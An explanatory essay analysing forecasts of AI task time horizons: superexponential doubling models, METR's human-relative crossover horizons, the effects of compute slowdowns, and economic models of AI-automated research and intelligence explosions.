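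Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon requires effective compute to grow by τ orders of magnitude. The second doubling then requires dτ, the third d²τ, and so on, where d is the doubling-difficulty factor. The horizon grows exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute if d is 1, faster if d is below 1, and more slowly if d is above 1.

Lifland's median estimate for d is 0.92. All the doublings together then require τ/(1 − 0.92), or 12.5τ. For example, if the first doubling took a threefold increase in effective compute, the horizon would become infinite after roughly a millionfold increase.

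Turning this into dates also requires a forecast of how fast effective compute grows. If compute grows by the same factor every month and the first doubling takes four months, all the doublings together take 4/0.08 = 50 months. The table shows how long this takes from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, for three values of d.

| Doublings | 80% horizon reached | Months if d = 1 | Months if d = 0.92 | Months if d = 0.85 |
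|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 149 hours, almost a working month | 28 | 22 | 18 |
| 14 | about 10 years | 56 | 34 | 24 |
| 21 | about 1,200 years | 84 | 41 | 26 |
| All | infinite | never | 50 | 27 |

Compared with exponential growth, d = 0.92 saves only six months over the first seven doublings, but 22 months over the first 14.

These dates also depend on steady growth in effective compute. An 8% slowdown in that growth with each doubling of the horizon would exactly cancel the effect of d = 0.92, and the doubling time would stay at four months. The model allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for faster progress as AI takes over research, so d alone doesn't determine the shape of the curve in calendar time.

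Lifland chose d partly by intuition. He estimated how hard some increases in the horizon would be relative to others, without looking at what his estimates implied. He thought that going from one week to four would take roughly two-thirds of the effort of going from one hour to four, which gives a d of about 0.93. He thought that going from one year to four would take only about an eighth of the effort of going from one week to four, which gives a d of about 0.7.

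No single value of d matches both judgements. Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin when horizons are somewhere between weeks and months, so the model may accelerate too early and then not enough. He tried other formulas, but none that were as simple fitted his intuitions better. A constant d of 0.7 would have fitted past data poorly and implied much faster growth than other trends suggest.

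### How much the forecasts depend on d

The table shows how forecast dates change when users set d to 1 and leave the other settings alone.

| Settings | Milestone | Date with d below 1 | Date with d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's, December 2025 | Automated coder | 2029 | 2034 |
| METR's example | Automated coder | 2028 | 2049 |
| The model's defaults | Superintelligence | July 2034 | after 2045 |
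| Settings for a 2027 scenario | Superintelligence | December 2027 | November 2034 |

The third row changes d from 0.92 and the fourth from 0.85. The second comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which criticises the AI Futures model for being too sensitive to the time horizon. METR's alternative has eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model.

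The effect of d varies so much partly because the other settings matter more when growth is exponential. With d below 1, the horizon grows quickly from months to centuries, so even a very demanding requirement for an automated coder adds little time. With d = 1, each doubling takes as much effort as the first, and the later ones can take many years if effective compute grows more slowly.

However, changing d alone may not be reasonable. Kokotajlo interprets a horizon as the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person than use the AI. On that interpretation, exponential growth would never produce an AI that beats people at tasks of every length, but he expects such an AI eventually. Someone who insists on exponential growth therefore needs a different interpretation of the horizon, and perhaps a different requirement for an automated coder. A faster starting pace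 can also offset much of the effect of d. With d = 1 and the more recent doubling time of about four months, Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder was 2030, only a year later than with his usual settings.

Kokotajlo didn't treat this faster pace as clear evidence that d is below 1. Other benchmarks had also sped up, including some that he didn't expect to grow superexponentially. He thought that the speed-up more likely came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results, and that companies couldn't keep expanding it at the same rate. He still considered it plausible that the speed-up was the start of a blow-up.

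The new model's later dates had little to do with d. Using central estimates and assuming superexponential growth, the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the AI Futures model predicted one in December 2031. A smaller boost from AI-assisted research before the superhuman coder arrives accounted for about two of the five years. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about one year, the need for computing power to run experiments added another, and changes to other estimates accounted for the rest.

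In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They had reduced their estimates of the current doubling time from about 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. With d = 0.92 and steady growth in effective compute, reducing the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the blow-up forward from 69 months away to 50, without any new evidence about d.

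Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in August. They also added two methods to the one based on METR's time horizons, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers' work. In December, Kokotajlo had wanted uplift data because he worried that METR would largely stop measuring horizons by 2027, as longer tasks became too expensive to build and time. Forecasters would then have no direct way to tell whether the horizon was heading for infinity or still growing exponentially.

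## Measuring AI against human success rates at each task length

METR's horizon measures AI systems against a fixed success rate, which people also fail to reach on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that 236 of the 249 timed human attempts at METR's single-step tasks succeeded, but only about half of the attempts at longer tasks did. An AI system that fails most eight-hour tasks could therefore do better on them than the people METR tested.

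Kwa and colleagues also calculated a 50% time horizon for people, using the same method as for AI systems. They expected it to be around eight hours, because METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, but it was only about 1.5 hours. OpenAI's o3 passed the human figure in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. The researchers consider the human figure artificially low because of how they paid people.

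*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing the success rates of AI systems and people at each task length. Its author calls the resulting measure a human-relative time horizon. This crossover horizon is the task length at which an AI system's fitted success rate falls to that of the human baseline, the people METR timed.

### Where the two curves cross

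The analysis writes METR's success curve in a slightly different form:

logit p = α + β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task length in minutes, and logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Since log₂ 1 is zero, the intercept α is the log odds of success on a one-minute task. The slope β, which is negative, is the change in log odds each time the task length doubles. The typical AI slope of 0.86 in METR's usual formula corresponds to a β of about −0.6.

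At a 50% success rate the odds are even, so logit p is zero and log₂ t = −α/β. The 50% horizon is therefore:

H₅₀ = 2^(−α/β)

For people, METR's data give an intercept α_h of 2.55 and a slope β_h of −0.39. GPT-5 has an intercept of 4.1 and a slope of −0.58. The 50% horizons are 98 minutes for people and 137 minutes for GPT-5. (These parameters are rounded, so recalculating from them gives slightly different horizons.)

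The curves cross where both give the same log odds:

α + β log₂ t = α_h + β_h log₂ t

Collecting the log₂ t terms on one side gives the crossover horizon:

H_c = 2^((α − α_h)/(β_h − β))

The numerator of the exponent is the AI system's lead over humans on one-minute tasks, and the denominator is how much that lead shrinks each time task length doubles. GPT-5's lead is 1.55 at one minute and shrinks by 0.19 per doubling, so it lasts for about eight doublings. With the unrounded parameters, the crossover is at 269 minutes, or about 4.5 hours.

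The next table shows the success rates that the two curves predict.

| Task length | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 39% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 7% | 3% |

GPT-5 also has a longer 80% horizon than people, at 26 minutes compared with about eight. It falls behind on long tasks because its success rate drops more steeply. The author argues that if people would succeed on only a few percent of month-long tasks, there is no reason to require 50% or 80% from a human-level AI. The human rate in the analysis is about 3%, which matches the curve for a calendar month of 720 hours. This figure comes from extending the curve far beyond any task METR has given people.

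### When each horizon becomes infinite

With a finite intercept, the 50% horizon can become infinite only if β reaches zero. The AI system would then be as likely to succeed at a ten-year task as at a ten-minute one. The author thinks this is probably unrealistic, so he or she doubts the *AI 2027* forecast that METR's own measure will become infinite.

The crossover horizon becomes infinite much more easily. If the AI system's slope equals the human slope, β_h − β is zero and the two curves are parallel. If the system also has the higher intercept, it stays ahead at every length, even though both success rates keep falling towards zero. An infinite horizon therefore doesn't imply unlimited ability, since the system only has to perform somewhat better than the human baseline. The author suggests that the forecasters' intuition about a blow-up may be right for this measure.

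For example, suppose an AI system's intercept is 1.6 above the human one, its slope is steeper by 0.20, and the difference in slope shrinks by 0.05 a year. The crossover horizon starts at 2^8 minutes, or 4.3 hours. It reaches 27 hours after one year, about 1,100 hours after two and 72 million hours after three, and becomes infinite after four. Yet the system's success rates improve steadily throughout.

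If the AI system's slope becomes flatter than the human one, the formula gives a tiny fraction of a minute. The curves now cross at that length, and the system has a higher success rate than humans on all longer tasks, so anyone charting the measure would have to record the horizon as infinite instead.

### A trend that doubles every two months

In the analysis, the crossover horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If both trends continued exponentially, the crossover horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon in November 2030.

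Most of this difference follows from the formula. METR's cross-domain study put the average AI slope at roughly 0.6 per doubling, ignoring the minus sign. If all AI systems had this slope, each doubling of the 50% horizon would raise the intercept by 0.6, and the crossover horizon would double 0.6/(0.6 − 0.39), or about 2.9, times. If the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months, the crossover horizon would double every 2.4 months, without any acceleration in AI progress. Growth would also stay exponential, because the AI slopes would not move closer to the human slope.

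The author nonetheless expects a blow-up, because AI slopes seem to be moving towards the human slope while AI intercepts are already higher. To test this, the author compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola, A/(t_c − t)^m, where t is now the date and t_c is the date of the blow-up. The hyperbola can fit almost any data more closely because it has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. The Akaike information criterion corrects for this by penalising extra parameters. Its values can be converted into Akaike weights, which add up to 1 and show the relative support for each curve.

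| Measure | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Crossover horizon | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The comparison strongly favors the hyperbola for the crossover horizon, but the two curves are nearly equal for the 50% horizon. A weight of 0.99 does not mean that a blow-up is 99% likely, because the comparison includes only two curves and assumes that one of them is adequate. The author's explanation also implies a different curve. If the gap between slopes closes at a steady rate, the logarithm of the crossover horizon grows hyperbolically, as in the example above, and the horizon itself rises much more steeply than a hyperbola.

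The author warns that the weights are also quite sensitive to which models are included. The author left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came before models trained to follow instructions. METR had to test GPT-2 with a different scaffold and record many of its results as zero, and it used a substitute for GPT-3 because the original was no longer available. These are reasonable grounds for excluding them, but the author kept GPT-3.5, for which METR also used a substitute.

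The hyperbola blows up on 2 September 2026 if people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks, as METR's human curve predicts. Stronger human baselines, with the same intercept but a flatter slope, move the date later. It becomes 28 December 2026 if people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and 16 April 2027 if they succeed on 80%.

### From 440 minutes to 444 billion

The analysis was nearly finished when METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5. The crossover horizon rose from 440 minutes for the previous model in the data, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 3.7 million years of full-time work.

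Its intercept was only about 0.76 above the human one, a smaller lead than GPT-5's. But its slope, −0.40, was almost the same as the human slope, with a gap of just under 0.02 before rounding. Dividing 0.76 by this gap gives about 39 doublings from one minute, or 444 billion minutes. A gap of 0.03 would have given 46 million minutes, and a gap of zero would have given infinity. At 444 billion minutes, both curves predict success in about four of every million attempts.

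METR's data can't determine a slope this precisely. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noticed that the model succeeded on a quarter of tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16. The fitted curve has to fall as tasks get longer, so it can only accommodate these results by becoming flatter. METR also found in March 2026 that a mistake in its method had made all its fitted curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but a small change in slope could alter the crossover horizon by a factor of thousands.

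The result depends just as heavily on the human data. If people succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, their slope would be about −0.26, and Claude Opus 4.5's crossover horizon would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon would be slightly longer under the same assumption, at 39.4 minutes, so changing the assumed human success rate reverses the order of the two models.

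The author warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally, but sees it as a sign that Claude Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's human baseline. One reader objected that the model was clearly not a superhuman programmer and suspected that its odd failures on shorter tasks had produced the number. The author replied that matching poorly motivated contractors doesn't make an AI as good as well-motivated engineers.

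### Weak baselines and noisy slopes

METR objects to using its human success rates mainly because many failures came from the pay scheme or a lack of expertise, and so are weak evidence of what people can do. The eight-hour limit on pay may also have lowered success on longer tasks. On RE-Bench, the pass mark was an average human score, so some people had to fall below it.

The author accepts that the baseline is weak, but argues that imperfect human data are better than a threshold with no known connection to human performance. The stronger baselines delay the projected blow-up by only four to seven months. The author expects that if METR collected better human data, AI systems would soon catch up with the new baseline too.

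This reply works only if human success keeps falling as tasks get longer, which all three baselines assume. If well-motivated experts succeeded equally often at every length, β_h would be zero, and the crossover horizon could become infinite only if the AI slope also reached zero, which is the same condition as for the 50% horizon. Whether the crossover horizon can become infinite more easily than the 50% horizon therefore depends on how people would do on tasks far longer than a day.

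There is very little evidence about human success rates on long tasks, since METR has measured human times for only a few of its tasks of eight hours or more. The author would prefer to measure people directly on much longer tasks. Given the cost, the author considers extending the curve a reasonable substitute, because the log odds of success have followed a straight line surprisingly well so far.

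The trend in AI slopes is also weak. Even among OpenAI's models, excluding GPT-2 and GPT-3, release dates explain only about 30% of the variation in slope. The trend across all companies became statistically significant only when Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the unusual results, was added. A straight-line projection suggests that AI slopes would match the human slope around 2029, about three years later than the hyperbola suggests. The author trusts the hyperbola more, because developers try to improve overall performance and may accept a slightly worse slope for a higher intercept.

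METR's later analysis gives a reason to doubt that the differences in slope are real. When METR used its fitted curves to predict results on groups of tasks it had left out, a single slope shared by all models predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information. If AI systems do share one slope and it is steeper than the human one, the crossover horizon can't become infinite.

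### The projected dates and later models

METR has since tested stronger models, which allows a rough check. The table gives the crossover horizon under each of the three human baselines. The first two columns' figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 come from the analysis, as does GPT-5's 4.5 hours. The rest follow from the formula and published horizons.

| Model | People succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks | 50% | 80% |
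|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5 hours | 29 min | 10 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 7.3 hours | 39 min | 13 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 444 billion min | 36 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | around 10^15 min | 7.4 hours | 25 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 1,300 hours | 16 hours | 2 hours |

The last two rows are the least certain, because they combine AI results from METR's enlarged suite with the human curve from the original one. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and the table uses 16. The model's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes comes from a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026).

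With METR's measured baseline, the crossover horizon became practically infinite in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, around nine months before the projected date. It then fell back to about eight working months with Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview still has a higher fitted success rate than Claude Opus 4.6 on all tasks shorter than about 32 hours, which covers METR's whole suite. Its crossover horizon is shorter only because its fitted curve is steeper and falls below the older model's on longer tasks, which nobody has tested.

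With the 50% baseline, the crossover horizon rose from 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested about four months after the older model's release. That is between four and five doublings, though some may come from the change of task suite. The slope barely changed, from −0.58 to about −0.59, so the rise came from a higher intercept and not from the flattening that would cause a blow-up.

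The crossover horizon depends heavily on the 50% horizon, which is uncertain. If Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were 20 hours instead of 16, with the same 80% horizon, its crossover horizon under the measured baseline would be about 34,000 hours instead of 1,300. At 55 hours, the top of METR's confidence interval, its slope would be flatter than the human slope, so the crossover horizon would be infinite. At 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval, the crossover horizon would be about 26 hours.

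## How compute and automated research could change the pace

AI progress comes mainly from more computing power (compute) and better algorithms, the methods for training and running models. The time horizon's doubling time should lengthen if compute grows more slowly, and could shorten if AI systems take over improving algorithms.

### How much of the growth comes from compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the time horizon as a function of effective compute, written here as training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Their model implies:

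horizon growth = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

These growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that grows 4.5-fold a year has a rate of ln 4.5, or 1.50. The constant γ sets how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute.

To estimate γ, the researchers needed models that shared the same algorithms but used different amounts of compute. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes, and inferred many of the models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. A single value fitted both families fairly well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

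Whitfill and colleagues then calculated the growth of A by dividing the observed growth of the horizon by γ and subtracting the growth of compute. This left a rate of 1.27, or about 3.5-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this with training compute, which has grown at a rate of 1.50, or about 4.5-fold a year, and attributes 1.27/(1.27 + 1.50), or 46%, of horizon growth to algorithms. The confidence interval for algorithmic progress runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, so the share could be between 31% and 71%. Two other methods give 40% and 52%.

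The horizon would not necessarily keep growing at 46% of its current pace if compute stopped growing, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need compute. Many algorithms also help large models much more than small ones. Tadepalli cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Without the changes whose benefits depend on scale, the gain was only about 2.6-fold.

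### What a compute slowdown would do

In the main version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research, so the growth rate of A settles at a constant multiple of the growth rate of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, for example from 4.5-fold a year to 2.1-fold, the horizon's growth rate halves too. In another version, research also depends on the number of staff, and halving compute's growth rate reduces the horizon's growth rate by about 45%.

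The table applies both versions to a doubling time of four months.

| Growth rate of compute | Doubling time if research depends only on compute | Doubling time if staff also matter |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 4 months |
| Half | 8 months | 7.3 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | about 12 months |
| Zero | no further growth | about 40 months |

A gradual fall in compute growth would therefore make horizon growth subexponential, even if nothing else went wrong.

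A slowdown delays distant milestones the most. If the horizon doubles every four months for two years and compute growth then halves, the first six doublings arrive on time, but the tenth comes after 56 months instead of 40, and the 14th after 88 months instead of 56. The researchers applied this reasoning to OpenAI's own 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, which is more doublings away, it arrives seven years later than it would on the trend.

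Those dates already look too late, because a one-month horizon is fewer than four doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At four months per doubling, AI systems would reach it in 2027, before the projected slowdown. The forecast also relies on a constant ratio between horizon growth and compute growth. METR's doubling time was 196 days over 2019–2025 but 131 days from 2023 onwards. Unless compute growth also became 50% faster, something other than compute contributed to the recent pace.

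The case that compute growth will eventually slow is stronger than the case for any particular date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long AI companies must wait for investments of different sizes. A company spending less than $30 million can rent chips almost immediately. A very large data centre or power plant, costing $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory, costing around $300 billion, takes four to five.

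### When AI researchers improve AI

Kwa and colleagues at METR also expected automation to speed up progress. They wrote in 2025 that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon.

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is again the efficiency of algorithms, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that measures how productive that labour is. Here λ and β have new meanings. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 52%. The exponent β, which is above zero, represents ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A lowers its proportional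 growth rate by 29%.

With L fixed, this is the power-law equation with an exponent of 1 − β. The exponent is below 1, so growth is subexponential, and exponential growth would require the number of researchers to keep increasing.

Now suppose AI systems can do all the research as well as people. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, L = CA, where C now stands for the compute that runs them. Substituting this gives:

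dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Even with compute fixed, growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A multiplies research output by 2^λ but makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard, so that doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last.

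The ratio λ/β must therefore exceed 1. Tadepalli lists published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision both include 1, so small errors could reverse the conclusion.

The equation also describes a growing number of AI researchers whose ability stays the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

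But the equation leaves out experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues treat as the only input. Which extreme is closer to the truth depends on how easily labour can replace compute in research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity is zero if research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, and rises as one can more easily replace the other. Counting all research compute as the input gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for AI labour to make up for scarce compute. Counting experiments at the scale of the largest models gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, even a million extra AI researchers would add little without more chips.

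### Each round of improvement takes time

Improvements compound continuously in the research equation, but in practice developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that a blow-up depends more on it than on the size of the improvements.

In the earlier example, dA/dt = 0.5A², A becomes infinite after two years. This doesn't happen in a spreadsheet that calculates A in six-month steps, and if improvements really arrive every six months, the spreadsheet is the correct model. Starting from 1, A then reaches about 3,200 after four years and 2.6 million after four and a half. This growth is much faster than exponential, but A remains finite at every date.

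Ord's theorem gives the general condition. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the improvement it brings. A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when both of these are true:

- the total time, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ..., is finite
- the total gain, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ..., grows without limit

If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the total gain is finite, A has a ceiling no matter how many rounds there are. The table shows three cases that start from A = 2 with a first round of six months.

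| Length of later rounds | Effect of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always six months | Squares A | 65,536 after two years, and finite at every date |
| Half the previous round | Adds 1 | Infinite after 12 months |
| Half the previous round | Adds 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on | Approaches 4 after 12 months |

In the second case, the improvements never get larger, and A blows up only because infinitely many rounds fit into a year. Larger improvements can't cause a blow-up if the rounds shorten too slowly. For example, if the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first, A doesn't blow up even if every round multiplies it by 2^A.

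This distinction can be hard to see from doubling times alone. The first case is a double exponential, so the average doubling time halves with every round even though the rounds don't get shorter. Someone watching only doubling times might expect a blow-up. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

An AI agent can complete a round of development in seconds by redesigning its own scaffold, but these gains would probably run out quickly without changes to the underlying model. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to be able to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

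With a minimum generation time, he expects growth to go through four phases. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, rounds shorten and growth becomes superexponential. Once the rounds can't get shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, A levels off as it approaches some limit, such as the best that current hardware or training data allow.

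For example, suppose every round doubles A. The first round takes six months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of half a month. Without the minimum, A would become infinite after 30 months. With it, A has grown about 65,000-fold by then and continues to double twice a month. For the first two years, A grows identically with or without the minimum.

The third phase would still be dangerous, because change can be very rapid without faster-than-exponential growth. If automation made everything ten times faster, a doubling time of four months would become 12 days. Growth would still be exponential, but AI companies would make as much progress each year as they would in a decade at the human pace.

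### Efficiency and the share of tasks AI can do

In Jones's equation, labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. AI can improve in efficiency, which is how much research output a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do, and in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do. With compute and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

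If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, an AI that could do half of all tasks would raise output at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. At 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the shortage of AI labour limits output. For example, if a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of another 1,000, its research output can't exceed that of 2,000 people, even if AI can do nearly every task.

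Tadepalli measures each requirement by a ratio that must be above 1. The ratio for efficiency is:

r_E = g_E/g_R

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. He estimates g_R at 0.86 from the growth of AI companies' staff and g_E at 0.92, so r_E is 1.07.

For capability, he needed to know how much AI research a longer time horizon would automate. He assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He also assumed that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), a Pareto distribution, which often describes quantities with a few very large values. He estimated k at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the remaining work. If 40% of working hours were in tasks beyond the current horizon, one doubling would reduce this to 16%, and a second to 6.5%.

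The ratio for capability is then:

r_C = ksg_h/((1 − σ)g_R)

METR's 131-day doubling time gives a horizon growth rate, g_h, of 1.93. Because compute is fixed, only the share s of that growth due to algorithms, 46%, counts. The number σ, set at 0.61, measures how easily more work on some research tasks can make up for less on others. The result is about 3.45, well above the threshold.

The estimate of k is less certain than this margin suggests. Tadepalli used the 96 METR tasks with measured human times, but he fitted k only to those longer than four hours, of which there are 15. Including tasks from one hour upwards lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. METR also chose these tasks to test AI agents, so their lengths may not match those of real research tasks. AI agents fail at some tasks shorter than their horizon and succeed at some longer ones, so a horizon doesn't divide tasks as neatly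 as he assumes.

Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The finding that efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations is more robust. Knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

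That growth rate is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. The most heavily weighted estimate, 1.17, comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on science questions. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, which excludes improvements that depend on scale, is 0.09. Using only the 1.17 estimate would give an r_E of 1.36, while using only the 0.09 estimate would give 0.10.

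Tadepalli's model implies that the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date whenever both ratios stay above 1. But it uses a continuous equation, so Ord's objection applies. With a minimum generation time, the same ratios would produce faster-than-exponential growth for a while, but the horizon would stay finite. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could stop the acceleration earlier, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could strengthen it.

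### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a gain in AI capability speeds up research, and whether the speedup is enough to produce a larger gain next time. Acceleration is self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour or compute.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI capability, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Without more staff or compute, maintaining that pace would require a seven-point gain in capability to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

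To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

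This average could hide a recent change. If all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, it would be 9% per point over the same eight points. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably rising and the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the calculation as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

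Growth could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process a million times more efficient, total efficiency would at most double, because the other process would still need as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains in work that a computer can easily check, such as making code run faster.

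Most of METR's tasks are easy to check, so the time horizon could accelerate along with AI research while progress on work that is harder to check stayed much slower.

There is also a slower feedback loop through money. More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. This could offset some of the expected slowdown in compute growth. But local opposition to data centres could weaken the loop, as could limits on how much of the economy's output can go into AI.

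### What AI companies have measured

The evidence that AI speeds up research comes largely from the companies that build AI. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI is already accelerating the company's work. It also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

Anthropic's fourfold figure is a self-assessment, and people may judge their own productivity badly. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. In an early 2025 METR experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. All these figures may describe only part of the work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes four times as fast, total output rises by only 60%.

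According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This test is closer than lines of code to measuring the judgement that full automation would need, although it covers single decisions and not whole projects.

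OpenAI has mostly published measures of AI use. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that starts near zero can grow that much and still be small. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that the steepest part, from late July, began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure research output.

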